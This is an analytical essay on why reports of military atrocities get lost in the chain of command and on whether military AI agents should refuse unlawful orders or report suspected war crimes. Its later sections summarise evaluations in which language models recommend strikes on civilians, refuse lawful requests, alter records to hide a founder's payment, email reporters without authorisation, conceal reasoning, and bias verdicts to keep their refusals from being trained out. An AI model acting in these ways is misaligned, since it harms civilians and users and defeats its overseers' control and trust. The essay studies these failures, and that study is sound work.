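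Accounts of the calls differ. Christopher Winfield said that Beck also suggested his son keep his head down until he came home, which Beck's statement doesn't mention. He also said he had left a message with Army criminal investigators, but an Army spokesman told ABC News (2010) that he had called without leaving one. If the spokesman was right, the investigators never received the tip, but Beck still did. Christopher Winfield had not named Gibbs, but he had identified his son, which was enough to find the platoon. He stopped calling at the request of his son, who was afraid of what an inquiry might set off.

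Martin Cook, a military ethicist at the Naval War College, thought it would have been irregular for Beck, a fairly junior sergeant, to contact officers who could start an investigation. Winfield's lawyer, Eric Montalvo, replied that Beck would have logged a call about a fire or a burglary. Montalvo's argument is stronger because Beck only had to write the message down and pass it to the officer above him.

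Eight days after the call, Gibbs shot Marach Agha and left an AK-47 at his feet, much as Winfield had predicted. Gibbs claimed that Agha had fired at him until the rifle jammed. Shortly afterwards, another sergeant fired the rifle without trouble and reported this to Ligsay, who took no action.

On 2 May, Gibbs, Morlock and Winfield took a cleric, Mullah Allah Dad, from his compound and killed him. Winfield said he had feared that the others would kill him if he refused. Winfield, who had tried to report the murders, was now a suspect in one, as Australian troopers were after "blooding". Two days after the killing, the district's leader accused the platoon of planting a grenade on the body. Quiggle sent a lieutenant to the village. With Gibbs nearby, two old men told the lieutenant they had seen the cleric holding a grenade, and he asked them to spread the word.

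The case came to light by accident, after Private Justin Stoner complained to a duty sergeant that soldiers were smoking hashish in his room. Stoner also mentioned that he and others had "executed a local national", but the sergeant did not report the killing because he thought Stoner was upset and needed to talk. The sergeant promised confidentiality, but by the next day the whole platoon knew about the complaint. Gibbs and six others beat Stoner in his room. Gibbs and Morlock later returned, threw two severed fingers on the floor and threatened to kill him. A physician's assistant saw Stoner's injuries, and Stoner was soon talking to Army investigators, who asked where the fingers had come from. Morlock then confessed on video, and the investigators found two fingers where he said they would be.

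All six causes were present in Maywand, but they do not explain how the two duty sergeants responded. Neither had any known reason to protect Gibbs. Each heard a soldier or his father describe a murder but did not treat the account as a report. This is a seventh cause, and probably the easiest to fix, because a duty sergeant can follow a written instruction to log every such call and send it to criminal investigators.

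### Who paid for Maywand

Courts-martial convicted 11 soldiers of offences ranging from murder to drug use, according to HeraldNet's *Army denies clemency in 2010 ‘thrill kill’ case*. Gibbs, who insisted the killings were legitimate, received a life sentence. An Army appeals court upheld his conviction in 2018, and Army Times' *Soldier convicted in triple combat murder case takes lawsuit to federal court* (2020) describes his later challenge.

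Winfield pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter and received three years. Before his trial, Army prosecutors asked the judge to exclude evidence that he had tried to raise the alarm, calling it irrelevant hearsay. That evidence bore on whether he had joined the plot willingly, though it could not excuse his part in the third killing. Major Robert Stelle, a prosecutor, later urged the base commander to shorten the sentence because Winfield had tried to blow the whistle and had testified against Gibbs. The commander refused without giving a reason.

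The Army charged no officers with crimes. Brigadier General Stephen Twitty, who investigated the brigade's leadership, wrote that he would have recommended relieving its commander, Colonel Harry Tunnell, if Tunnell had still been in command. Military Times' *Report blames lapses on Stryker commander* (2013) reports that Twitty did not think Tunnell's failings had led to the murders. Tunnell received a letter of admonition, according to The Washington Times (2011). Human Rights First doubted that Twitty's investigation was complete, citing a New York Times report that soldiers had reported four more civilian deaths up the chain of command and nobody had investigated them.

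### The arithmetic of a broken link

A calculation shows why one implicated officer does so much damage. Suppose a report must pass through four officers, each of whom independently has a 0.8 probability of forwarding it. The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often officers forward such reports.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance that the report arrives |
|---|---|---|
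| No officer is implicated | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 41% |
| The first officer is implicated and forwards with probability 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 5% |
| As above, but the other three always forward | 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 10% |
| First officer implicated, with a separate route that works half the time | 1 − (0.949 × 0.5) | 53% |
| First officer implicated, and the separate route returns the report to him | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 5% |

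When reports must pass through four officers in turn, more than half are lost even if each officer is fairly conscientious. If the first officer is implicated, better training for the other three does little, because they cannot forward reports they never receive.

A report sent through both the chain of command and a separate route is lost only if both fail. The chain fails 94.9 per cent of the time and the separate route 50 per cent, so both fail about 47 per cent of the time. If the separate office sends the report back to the implicated officer, he has the same reasons to bury it, and the chance that it gets through stays at 5 per cent. He might behave better once he knows that outsiders have a copy, but only if someone outside checks what he did with it.

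If the second officer is not implicated too, reporting directly to him would work 51 per cent of the time, almost as often as using the separate route. At My Lai, the officer above Barker was Henderson, who was also implicated.

The calculation overstates the benefit of the separate route because it assumes that the two routes fail independently. An outside office that relies on the command for its facts will tend to fail in the same cases as the command. The calculation also assumes that somebody reports, which Winfield did not dare to do.

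### Protecting the witness

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act, passed by Congress in 1988, forbids superiors to punish service members for reporting wrongdoing, for example by demoting or reassigning them. It covers reports to members of Congress and inspectors general, and later amendments extended it to many reports made within the chain of command. A service member who suffers a reprisal can complain to an inspector general, and a board can correct the member's record. Since 2019, retaliation has also been a separate offence under the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

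Inspectors general uphold few reprisal complaints. TIME cites a 2003 finding by GAO, Congress's audit office, that in most of the cases it reviewed, management had convinced an inspector general that it would have acted the same way if the complainant had reported nothing. Commanders have many legitimate reasons to reassign a soldier or give him a poor evaluation, so a reprisal can be hard to tell from an ordinary decision.

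The published success rates are also hard to interpret because the Department of Defense Inspector General left out complaints it had dismissed after a preliminary inquiry, according to POGO's *Pentagon Watchdogs Rarely Side with Military Whistleblowers*. Suppose inspectors receive 100 complaints, dismiss 80 early and uphold four of the other 20. They can report a 20 per cent success rate, although only 4 per cent of complainants won. A draft GAO report, quoted in POGO's *Investigators Prematurely Closed Military Whistleblower Cases, States Draft GAO Report*, found that the shares of cases fully investigated and substantiated had both generally fallen between 2006 and early 2011. GAO later found that 43 per cent of the cases coded as fully investigated in fiscal year 2013 had not been, according to POGO's *Letter to Pentagon Watchdog To Address Internal Misconduct*.

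A low substantiation rate does not by itself show that inspectors favour commanders, since some complaints are frivolous, as POGO concedes. Delay is a clearer failing. Cases closed in fiscal years 2013 and 2014 took an average of 526 days, nearly three times the department's own limit. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019) found that inspectors general met some but not all of their goals for speed and quality in 2018.

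GAO found no substantiated reprisal against anyone who had reported a war crime in the Middle East or Africa from 2013 to 2022. That could mean that commanders rarely punished people for reporting, that those they punished did not complain, or that inspectors could not prove the complaints. Very few people reported anything, so even with complete records, the finding would be weak evidence that reprisals were rare.

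The Act is also poorly suited to what happened in Maywand. Gibbs told Winfield that he would "go home in a body bag", and assault and threats were already crimes. Winfield needed someone to take him out of the platoon that day, which an inspector's finding a year and a half later could not have done.

### Investigators from outside the unit

Army and Navy criminal investigators do not answer to the captain or colonel whose soldiers they question. In Maywand, investigators learned more from Stoner and Morlock within days than the battalion had learned in four months. They asked how the platoon had got the fingers, whereas Abrahams had asked whether the soldiers' stories matched.

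Investigators are less effective when they arrive late. SOFX's *NYT Investigation Finds Green Berets Cleared Despite Evidence in Afghan Detainee Deaths* summarises the case of an Army Special Forces team in Nerkh, Afghanistan, whose former translators said that its leaders knew of detainees' killings. In December 2012 the Special Forces held three internal inquiries, which all cleared the team. The officers in charge accepted the team's account that Afghan forces had held the detainees, and dismissed the allegations as insurgent propaganda. A separate criminal investigation lasted nine years and ended in 2022 without charges. An Army spokeswoman said the cases had been "fully investigated and adjudicated". The team may have been innocent, but investigators would have found the case much harder to prove after three inquiries had accepted its account.

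Investigators also cannot decide what happens to their findings. In another Afghan case, American soldiers accused members of SEAL Team 2 of abusing detainees. Captain Robert Smith, who was in charge of the East Coast SEALs, decided how to handle the case. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Smith thought the witnesses, questioned five months later, were too inconsistent to justify even a pretrial hearing on the abuse. He considered it "evident" that Afghan militiamen had mistreated the detainees and that the SEALs had not reported it, yet he also dismissed the charges of failing to report. Inconsistent testimony is a reasonable ground for dropping an assault charge, but it does not explain why Smith dismissed the failure-to-report charges, since he accepted the facts behind them.

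### Who decides whether to prosecute

In December 2021, Congress passed a law that moved some of these decisions from commanders to specialist prosecutors called special trial counsel. They decide whether to bring charges of murder, manslaughter, sexual assault and several other serious crimes, including retaliation. If the farm killing happened today, they would decide whether to try the sergeant.

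Commanders had long opposed the change. They said that a commander answers for his unit's conduct and so needs the power to punish misconduct, and that soldiers take more notice of an officer who can use it. The doctrine of command responsibility assumes that he has this power. Commanders also argued that they would send difficult cases to trial that a prosecutor might drop for fear of losing. In 2014 a panel set up by Congress recommended that senior commanders keep the power to send cases to trial. It found no evidence that removing it in allied armies had led more victims of sexual assault to report. A commission appointed by Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin recommended the opposite in 2021, partly because many victims did not trust commanders to decide fairly.

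The Maywand case supports both sides of the debate over whether commanders should control prosecutions. Commanders controlled the Maywand prosecutions, and 11 of the 12 soldiers charged were convicted. But the senior commander was at Lewis-McChord, far from the platoon and from the officers who had accepted its stories, and the highest-ranking defendant was a staff sergeant. After My Lai, commanders dropped most of the charges, including those against the division's general. Smith's decision is the clearest example of the conflict of interest, because he was judging men from his own community.

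Under the reform, commanders still decide whether to prosecute many of the offenses involved in a cover-up. Failing to report a crime and making a false statement are not among the offenses assigned to the special trial counsel, although the counsel can take such a charge if it is related to a murder they are handling. If they decline the murder case, the decision whether to prosecute a captain who suppressed the report goes back to his own superiors.

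A prosecutor cannot act on a killing that nobody has reported. Australia gave charging decisions to an independent director of military prosecutions in 2006, three years before the first murder described in the Brereton report. Patrols hid those killings by lying to the officers above them, so the director had no case to consider.

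## Should a military AI agent refuse unlawful orders?

The case for building AI agents that refuse orders is strong for manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot a prisoner, and much weaker for orders whose legality is doubtful. In tests, language models refuse most openly criminal requests, but they also refuse lawful requests and recommend unlawful attacks in simulated battles. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the AI company Anthropic, partly because its model had refused some requests.

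### Many hands

A large crime usually needs many people, and some of them may refuse. Most officers posted to the villages around Kafr Qasim did not carry out Major Malinki's order to shoot people who broke the curfew. If an army replaced such officers with AI agents that always obeyed, the agents would carry out the order in every village.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a public statement in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment that professional troops exercise every day. His main objection was that current systems were too unreliable, and he did not rule out such weapons permanently.

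*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes a general design rule that developers should build AI agents to reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for (summarised in Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). O'Keefe and colleagues call systems that obey orders even when they are illegal "AI henchmen". Their proposal draws on the law governing human agents, who must obey the law whatever their employer wants, so that nobody can escape responsibility by hiring someone else to do the harm.

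Soldiers have a poor record of refusing unlawful orders, which limits how much protection an army would lose by replacing them with AI agents. Michael Bernhardt refused to take part in the My Lai massacre, and other soldiers still killed hundreds of villagers. An agent could do better, because it has no career to protect and no comrades to fear. But copies of one model tend to respond alike, so eight copies at eight crossroads will probably all refuse or all shoot, whereas eight policemen may make different decisions.

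Agents have also not yet replaced most of these people. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that public debate about fully autonomous weapons distracts from the tools armies already use to find and rank targets for humans to approve. The United States credits such tools with producing about 1,000 targets a day in its war on Iran. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to check each target. A check that short is a weak safeguard, so it matters whether the software would refuse to list an obviously protected site.

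### Which orders should an agent refuse?

If the sergeant at the farm orders an armed robot to shoot the captive, the robot should refuse, because the order is manifestly unlawful. It should also refuse to fire on shipwrecked survivors. In the case of the sleeping bomb-maker, the agent cannot tell whether the harm to the children in the house would be excessive, but it can report that they are there and wait for a person to confirm the order.

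An agent may have less reason than a soldier to presume that orders are lawful. The law lets soldiers presume this partly because they see little of the wider operation, but an agent connected to several databases may have more information than the officer using it. At Minab, an agent with access to both the targeting database and the analyst's notes could have noticed that they conflicted. A soldier who knew that the target was a school full of children would have to refuse, and an agent with the same information should too.

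But an agent can act only on the information it receives. An officer could describe the captive as an armed attacker, or divide the task so that one agent supplies coordinates and another launches the missile. Each agent would then be like a pilot who is given the location of a single power plant but not the wider plan.

### Refusing to act and blocking a human

If an AI agent refuses to shoot a captive, the sergeant can still do it himself, but an agent that disables his rifle has taken control of his actions. The two powers need separate justifications because humans can still act after a mistaken refusal but not after a mistaken block.

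In 2021, Grimal and Pollard argued in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* for machines that override unlawful commands, much as an aircraft's anti-stall system pushes the nose down when a pilot has raised it too far. They proposed "robot rules of engagement", under which several independent systems would each check one aspect of an order. The machine would keep reassessing the target and the expected civilian harm, and would look for signs that the human was acting from revenge or self-preservation. It could reject even a lawful order if it found human error.

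Their analogy also shows the danger, since, as they acknowledge, a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019. A machine built to override commanders who seek revenge would also have to judge their motives, which courts find difficult even after months of evidence. An AI agent can refuse manifestly unlawful orders without judging motives or controlling anyone else's weapon.

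Sometimes an agent controls the only means of carrying out an order, so refusing the order also blocks it. Grimal and Pollard test their proposal on the most extreme example, a nuclear launch. An army could avoid the problem by keeping a way for people to carry out orders manually, but then those people would again be the only safeguard.

### Four objections

Some lawyers object that refusing an order requires human judgment. Grimal and Pollard cite the view that a soldier who disobeys must exercise agency and nuanced reasoning. They expect future machines to decide well enough to count, at first sight, as "conscious", but nobody knows how to verify the claim their case depends on. A simpler answer is that manifestly unlawful orders are the ones that can be recognized without nuanced reasoning. The objection remains strong for disputes about proportionality, which the agent should pass to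 a person.

A second objection is that armies will not buy weapons that refuse orders. Yet armies already depend on soldiers whom the law requires to refuse clearly criminal orders. Grimal and Pollard argue that the duty to take precautions in attack will eventually require commanders to use such machines and respect their refusals. Their prediction is optimistic, since a government can choose a more obedient supplier. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore have regulators certify agents for high-risk government work before deployment. If every supplier had to meet the same standard, no supplier would lose contracts for meeting it.

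Mistaken refusals could also kill soldiers. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 orders, of which ten are manifestly unlawful. If it refuses all ten but also refuses 1 per cent of the lawful orders, it makes about 100 mistaken refusals, and only about one refusal in eleven is correct. If it wrongly refuses only one lawful order in 10,000, about ten of its eleven refusals are correct. These numbers are invented, but when unlawful orders are rare, an agent needs a very low error rate for most of its refusals to be correct.

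The harm from a mistaken refusal also depends on the order. Refusing to intercept an incoming missile could kill a ship's crew, while refusing to shoot a man who is already tied up would do the army almost no harm, because he poses no threat. Designers could therefore start by having agents refuse orders to attack captives, the shipwrecked and the wounded, where refusing is safest and the law is clearest.

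The last objection is that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. This is a good argument against company rules that forbid lawful operations, but a weaker one against an agent that applies rules the state already imposes on its own soldiers. Shoker and Dorsey would require states to prove that they can use an AI system lawfully before they use it, and companies to supply the information needed to check. Someone would still have to decide what the agent treats as manifestly unlawful. A company's engineers have no more authority than a drone operator to decide whether the boat strikes are part of an armed conflict, but they can make an agent refuse to kill shipwrecked survivors without deciding that.

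### How models behave in tests

In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 short requests that violated the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary law, including one for advice on disguising fighters as civilians. Refusal rates ranged from 88.82 per cent for Mistral Large to 100 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other language models judged the answers.

The models differed much more in how often they explained their refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini refused almost everything but gave a reason for only about 8 per cent of the requests, compared with 80 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers added a general instruction citing the law, o3-mini's figure rose to 32 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 25 to 98 per cent. Explanations matter in the field because an operator who sees only "I can't help with that" cannot tell a legal objection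 from a malfunction.

These requests were single questions that openly asked for help with a crime. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested conditions closer to command by running 90 simulated crises in which three models acted as agents over several turns. All three chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Training a model to refuse criminal requests does not help much if the model proposes the unlawful strike itself. Drinkall used publicly available models and does not claim that versions adapted for armed forces would behave the same way.

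*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Military law experts wrote checklists for judging the recommendations, and three language models applied them. A model's compliance score is the share of legal constraints that its recommendations followed.

| Model | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
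|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied with the law slightly less often when it answered. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal and compliance are "completely decoupled", but their figures do not support this, because the three models that refused most often also have the three highest compliance scores. The choice of scenarios the models refused is better evidence. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence and legal problems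 were similar. The models were evidently reacting to the sensitivity of the subject rather than the legality of the operation.

The three models that graded the answers were also among the nine being tested, which could have biased the results in their favour. That does not explain why the small models did badly, sometimes approving direct strikes on hospitals. A drone that loses its radio link might have to rely on a model of this size. When the researchers compressed Llama 3.2 3B to run on limited hardware, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent.

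An AI model that refuses to answer a legal question can leave a soldier without the guidance he needs. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on military rules and counted refusal as a failure, because refusals tended to occur on important questions such as the treatment of detainees. The models seldom refused, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent, for Qwen 3 Next. Their accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent.

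Models can also defer to rules that deserve no deference. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether 18 model configurations would help users evade rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time, and in more than half of those refusals they discussed what was wrong with the rule. The rules came from bodies such as governments and landlords rather than armies, but the result suggests that a soldier who asks an agent how to resist an unlawful order might be told to obey it.

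Even a model with better scores may behave differently when it is not being tested. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments in which capable agents overrode explicit prohibitions and concealed their reasoning. She calls the danger "performative compliance" and recommends monitoring agents after deployment.

### "All lawful purposes"

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

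The Pentagon and Anthropic were not arguing about manifestly unlawful orders, such as orders to kill prisoners, which a contract for lawful purposes already excludes. Anthropic's two limits also covered operations that might be lawful. An agent that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would have broken neither side's terms. But under the Pentagon's wording, the department would in practice decide what was lawful, and it considers the boat strikes lawful.

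On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the first designation and accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. According to the passages it published, its system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. This limit therefore relied on the government's rules, whereas Anthropic had wanted to set its own. OpenAI also said it kept control of its safety systems.

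Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had used two different statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company. It called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was invalid under a military procurement law and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June.

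On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The evidence, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this concern reasonable and held that the statute did not require a hostile motive, while the dissenting judge thought it did. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority also reasoned that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic could not alter the model after delivery.

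Although the ruling did not concern a refusal to commit a war crime, it makes any tendency to refuse a commercial risk, because a supplier cannot easily prove that its agent will refuse only unlawful orders. Developers also work to remove refusals from models for military customers, and Anthropic had resolved the ones the court cited, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

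Congress could set the limits itself, which would answer the objection to a company veto. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous killing, domestic surveillance and nuclear launches. The bill would restrict the department, so making AI agents refuse unlawful orders would require a separate rule.

### Who is liable when an agent obeys?

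If the sergeant orders a robot to shoot the captive and it fires, the sergeant is guilty of murder, just as if he had used his own rifle. An operator who knowingly passes on the order is in a similar position to Private Reed and could not use following orders as a defense.

Liability is less clear when nobody ordered a crime. If a commander tells an agent to attack enemy positions and it attacks a clinic instead, the commander did not intend to hit the clinic, and a court cannot convict the software. Drinkall notes that scholars call this a "responsibility gap". Command responsibility may not fill it, because that doctrine holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, and a machine may be incapable of committing a crime. Scharf and Bazzy's idea of "digital subordinates" is an attempt to solve this problem.

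Test results could narrow the gap by warning commanders of the danger. A commander who read that a compressed model complied with 7.5 per cent of legal constraints, and used it to choose targets anyway, could hardly call the outcome an honest mistake, and a court might find him reckless. But Shoker and Dorsey point out that the leading laboratories do not test for military legal compliance when deciding whether a model is safe to sell. Without such results, a commander could more easily say that he had no warning.

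A developer could be criminally liable for knowingly helping someone commit a war crime, but ordinary sales to an army would seldom prove that knowledge. Civil claims are also difficult in the United States, where a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, gave manufacturers a defence against many lawsuits over military equipment built to the government's specifications. That defence could protect a company that built an obedient agent because the Pentagon had asked for one.

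O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on the agent itself without giving it the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado compares this to Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts, which can hold separate assets and face claims or sanctions without being legal persons. A fund attached to an agent could compensate a victim's family, but it would not punish whoever gave the order. The state would still be responsible under international law for what its forces did with the agent.

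An obedient agent could also make it harder to convict the person who gave the order. At the farm, Private Reed's confession exposed the sergeant. If the sergeant had used a robot with nobody else present, the prosecutor would have needed the robot's records, and the sergeant might have been the first person able to delete them.

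## Whom should a military AI agent report to?

A military AI agent should report suspected war crimes to at least two offices outside the command of the person implicated, and a human in those offices should decide what to do next. No American rule yet requires this. Directive 2311.01 binds service members, civilian employees and contractors, not software. The evidence for this design comes mostly from human reporting failures and from tests of AI models in simulated offices, not from armies.

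### Who must act on what an agent records?

An analyst who reads an agent's warning that a strike may have hit prisoners must report a potential violation, just as if she had watched the video herself. A contractor's engineer who finds the warning in the logs has the same duty. If the warning goes unread, no one has a duty to report it, and the evidence stays on a server until it is overwritten.

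An AI agent's warnings also affect the commander's legal liability. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a commander had information alarming enough to justify an inquiry, and three unread alerts from his own system might well meet that test. Under the Medina instruction, a court-martial would require actual knowledge of the crimes, so an American officer could be safer leaving the alerts unopened. An armed force that fields such an agent without assigning someone to read its warnings gives some commanders a reason not to read them.

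*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) points out that current technical protocols can show that someone authorised an agent to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a register that ties each AI system to an identified legal person, which for a military agent would presumably be the armed force. This would help an investigator trace an agent, but someone would still have to read the agent's reports.

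Congress could decide who must receive a military AI agent's reports. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) write in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that senators are moving to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI but that important gaps remain in protecting civilians. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, calls for limits in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. A short clause in that bill could make an agent's warning count as a report under the directive and name the offices that must receive it.

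### Robots as witnesses

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the late 2000s that robots serving beside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations. He thought their presence alone might deter crimes. He cited the Army's 2006 survey in Iraq, in which many soldiers and marines did not say they would report a comrade for killing a civilian. But a robot would deter soldiers only if they expected someone to act on its report, and a patrol that plants weapons to mislead a camera could mislead a robot the same way.

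Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a drone in Hugh Thompson's place above My Lai. They call an AI system a tool if it has little discretion over goals, a coach if it can advise on goals but soldiers can ignore it, and an enforcer if soldiers cannot ignore it. A drone that showed Calley pictures of unarmed villagers would be a coach. One that recorded his decision to carry on and reported it to a higher headquarters would leave him less freedom, and one that threatened to shoot would be an enforcer. They thought such a drone was not yet possible and did not urge armies to build one.

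Reporting is the most promising of these roles because it leaves control of the weapons with humans. But "higher headquarters" doesn't specify clearly enough who should receive the report. At My Lai, Barker and Henderson commanded the next two headquarters above the company, so a drone that reported to either would have achieved no more than Thompson did.

### AI in civilian-harm work

The Pentagon already uses AI in civilian protection, but it has far fewer people to act on the results. According to an unreleased official report described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Defence officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the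 Minab school strike.

Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that service members use Maven and another AI system, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment. One defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. That claim is hard to believe after Minab, where commanders used Maven to compile the target list from outdated information. None of these accounts describes an AI system that sends suspected violations to investigators.

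Senior officers had wanted to keep more of the human staff. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that Hegseth offered commanders three options in early 2025: cut 65 per cent of the civilian protection staff, keep one small central office, or close the programme. Nine chose the first and two refused all three. Central Command warned in a memo of an "increased risk of target misidentification".

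The Pentagon's civilian protection programme may partly recover. Bowman (2026), in NPR's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, reports that the number of specialists fell from more than 150 to about two dozen and that a plan would raise it to about 70, though Hegseth had not approved the plan by the end of August. In September, ProPublica's *Empty Seat* quoted the Pentagon as saying it remained committed to its civilian-harm responsibilities.

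### Models that report without being asked

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, which included checking whether they would report wrongdoing without being told to. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports that all six models occasionally contacted outsiders. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and discovered that luxury hotels received over 200 times more water per person than the slums. When executives tried to reverse its changes, it emailed reporters, whose addresses the test had provided.

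In the cases the researchers reviewed, models acted only on what looked like very clear evidence of mass harm, and only when the prompts had made whistleblowing a noticeable option. The researchers still worried that a model might misjudge the evidence or be misled by its prompts into believing in a crime that never happened.

A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in two invented scenarios, 20 times each. In the first, an AI company was about to publish a misleading safety claim, and its leaders told the agent to drop its objection. The researchers counted the runs in which the agent itself tried to send confidential information outside the company. In the second, a company founder asked for help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself, and the researchers counted the runs in which the agent altered company records in ways that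 could hide it.

| Model | Unauthorised outside disclosure (of 20 runs) | Records altered (of 20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 1 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
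| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 |

Agents tried to disclose information to outsiders in nine of 260 runs and altered records in 119. The researchers, some of whom work for Anthropic, were searching for failures and developed the scenarios against particular models, so the totals are not forecasts and the table cannot be used to rank the companies. But the results suggest that an army should worry less about agents contacting newspapers than about agents altering the log at an officer's request.

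Neither scenario measured how often a model accuses an innocent person, because the wrongdoing was real in both. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) shows how to measure false reports, though its subject is faulty programming tests. Independent auditors confirmed the defects, and a model checked each agent's complaint against the list of confirmed defects. A complaint about the wrong defect counted as false, even if it was plausible. An army could measure false reports in exercises by staging both violations and lawful strikes that look like violations.

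Lynch and colleagues also found that a model's judgment can be biased towards the result it favours. They asked models whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions, when it had plainly refused on ethical grounds, and said that a verdict of "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong verdict in 85.6 per cent of 90 attempts, and in 16.7 per cent when the researchers reversed the consequence. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent with the same change. Four models from other companies were wrong between 1.1 and 14.4 per cent of the time under the original wording, but the test used refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend.

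A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 per cent. Under the original definition, an option to decline reduced it to 4.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong verdict 26.7 per cent of the time. An agent with information that the words "war crime" could end a colonel's career might bias its answer in the same way. The safer approach is for the agent to report what the video shows and for a person to decide the legal classification.

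### What the developers allow

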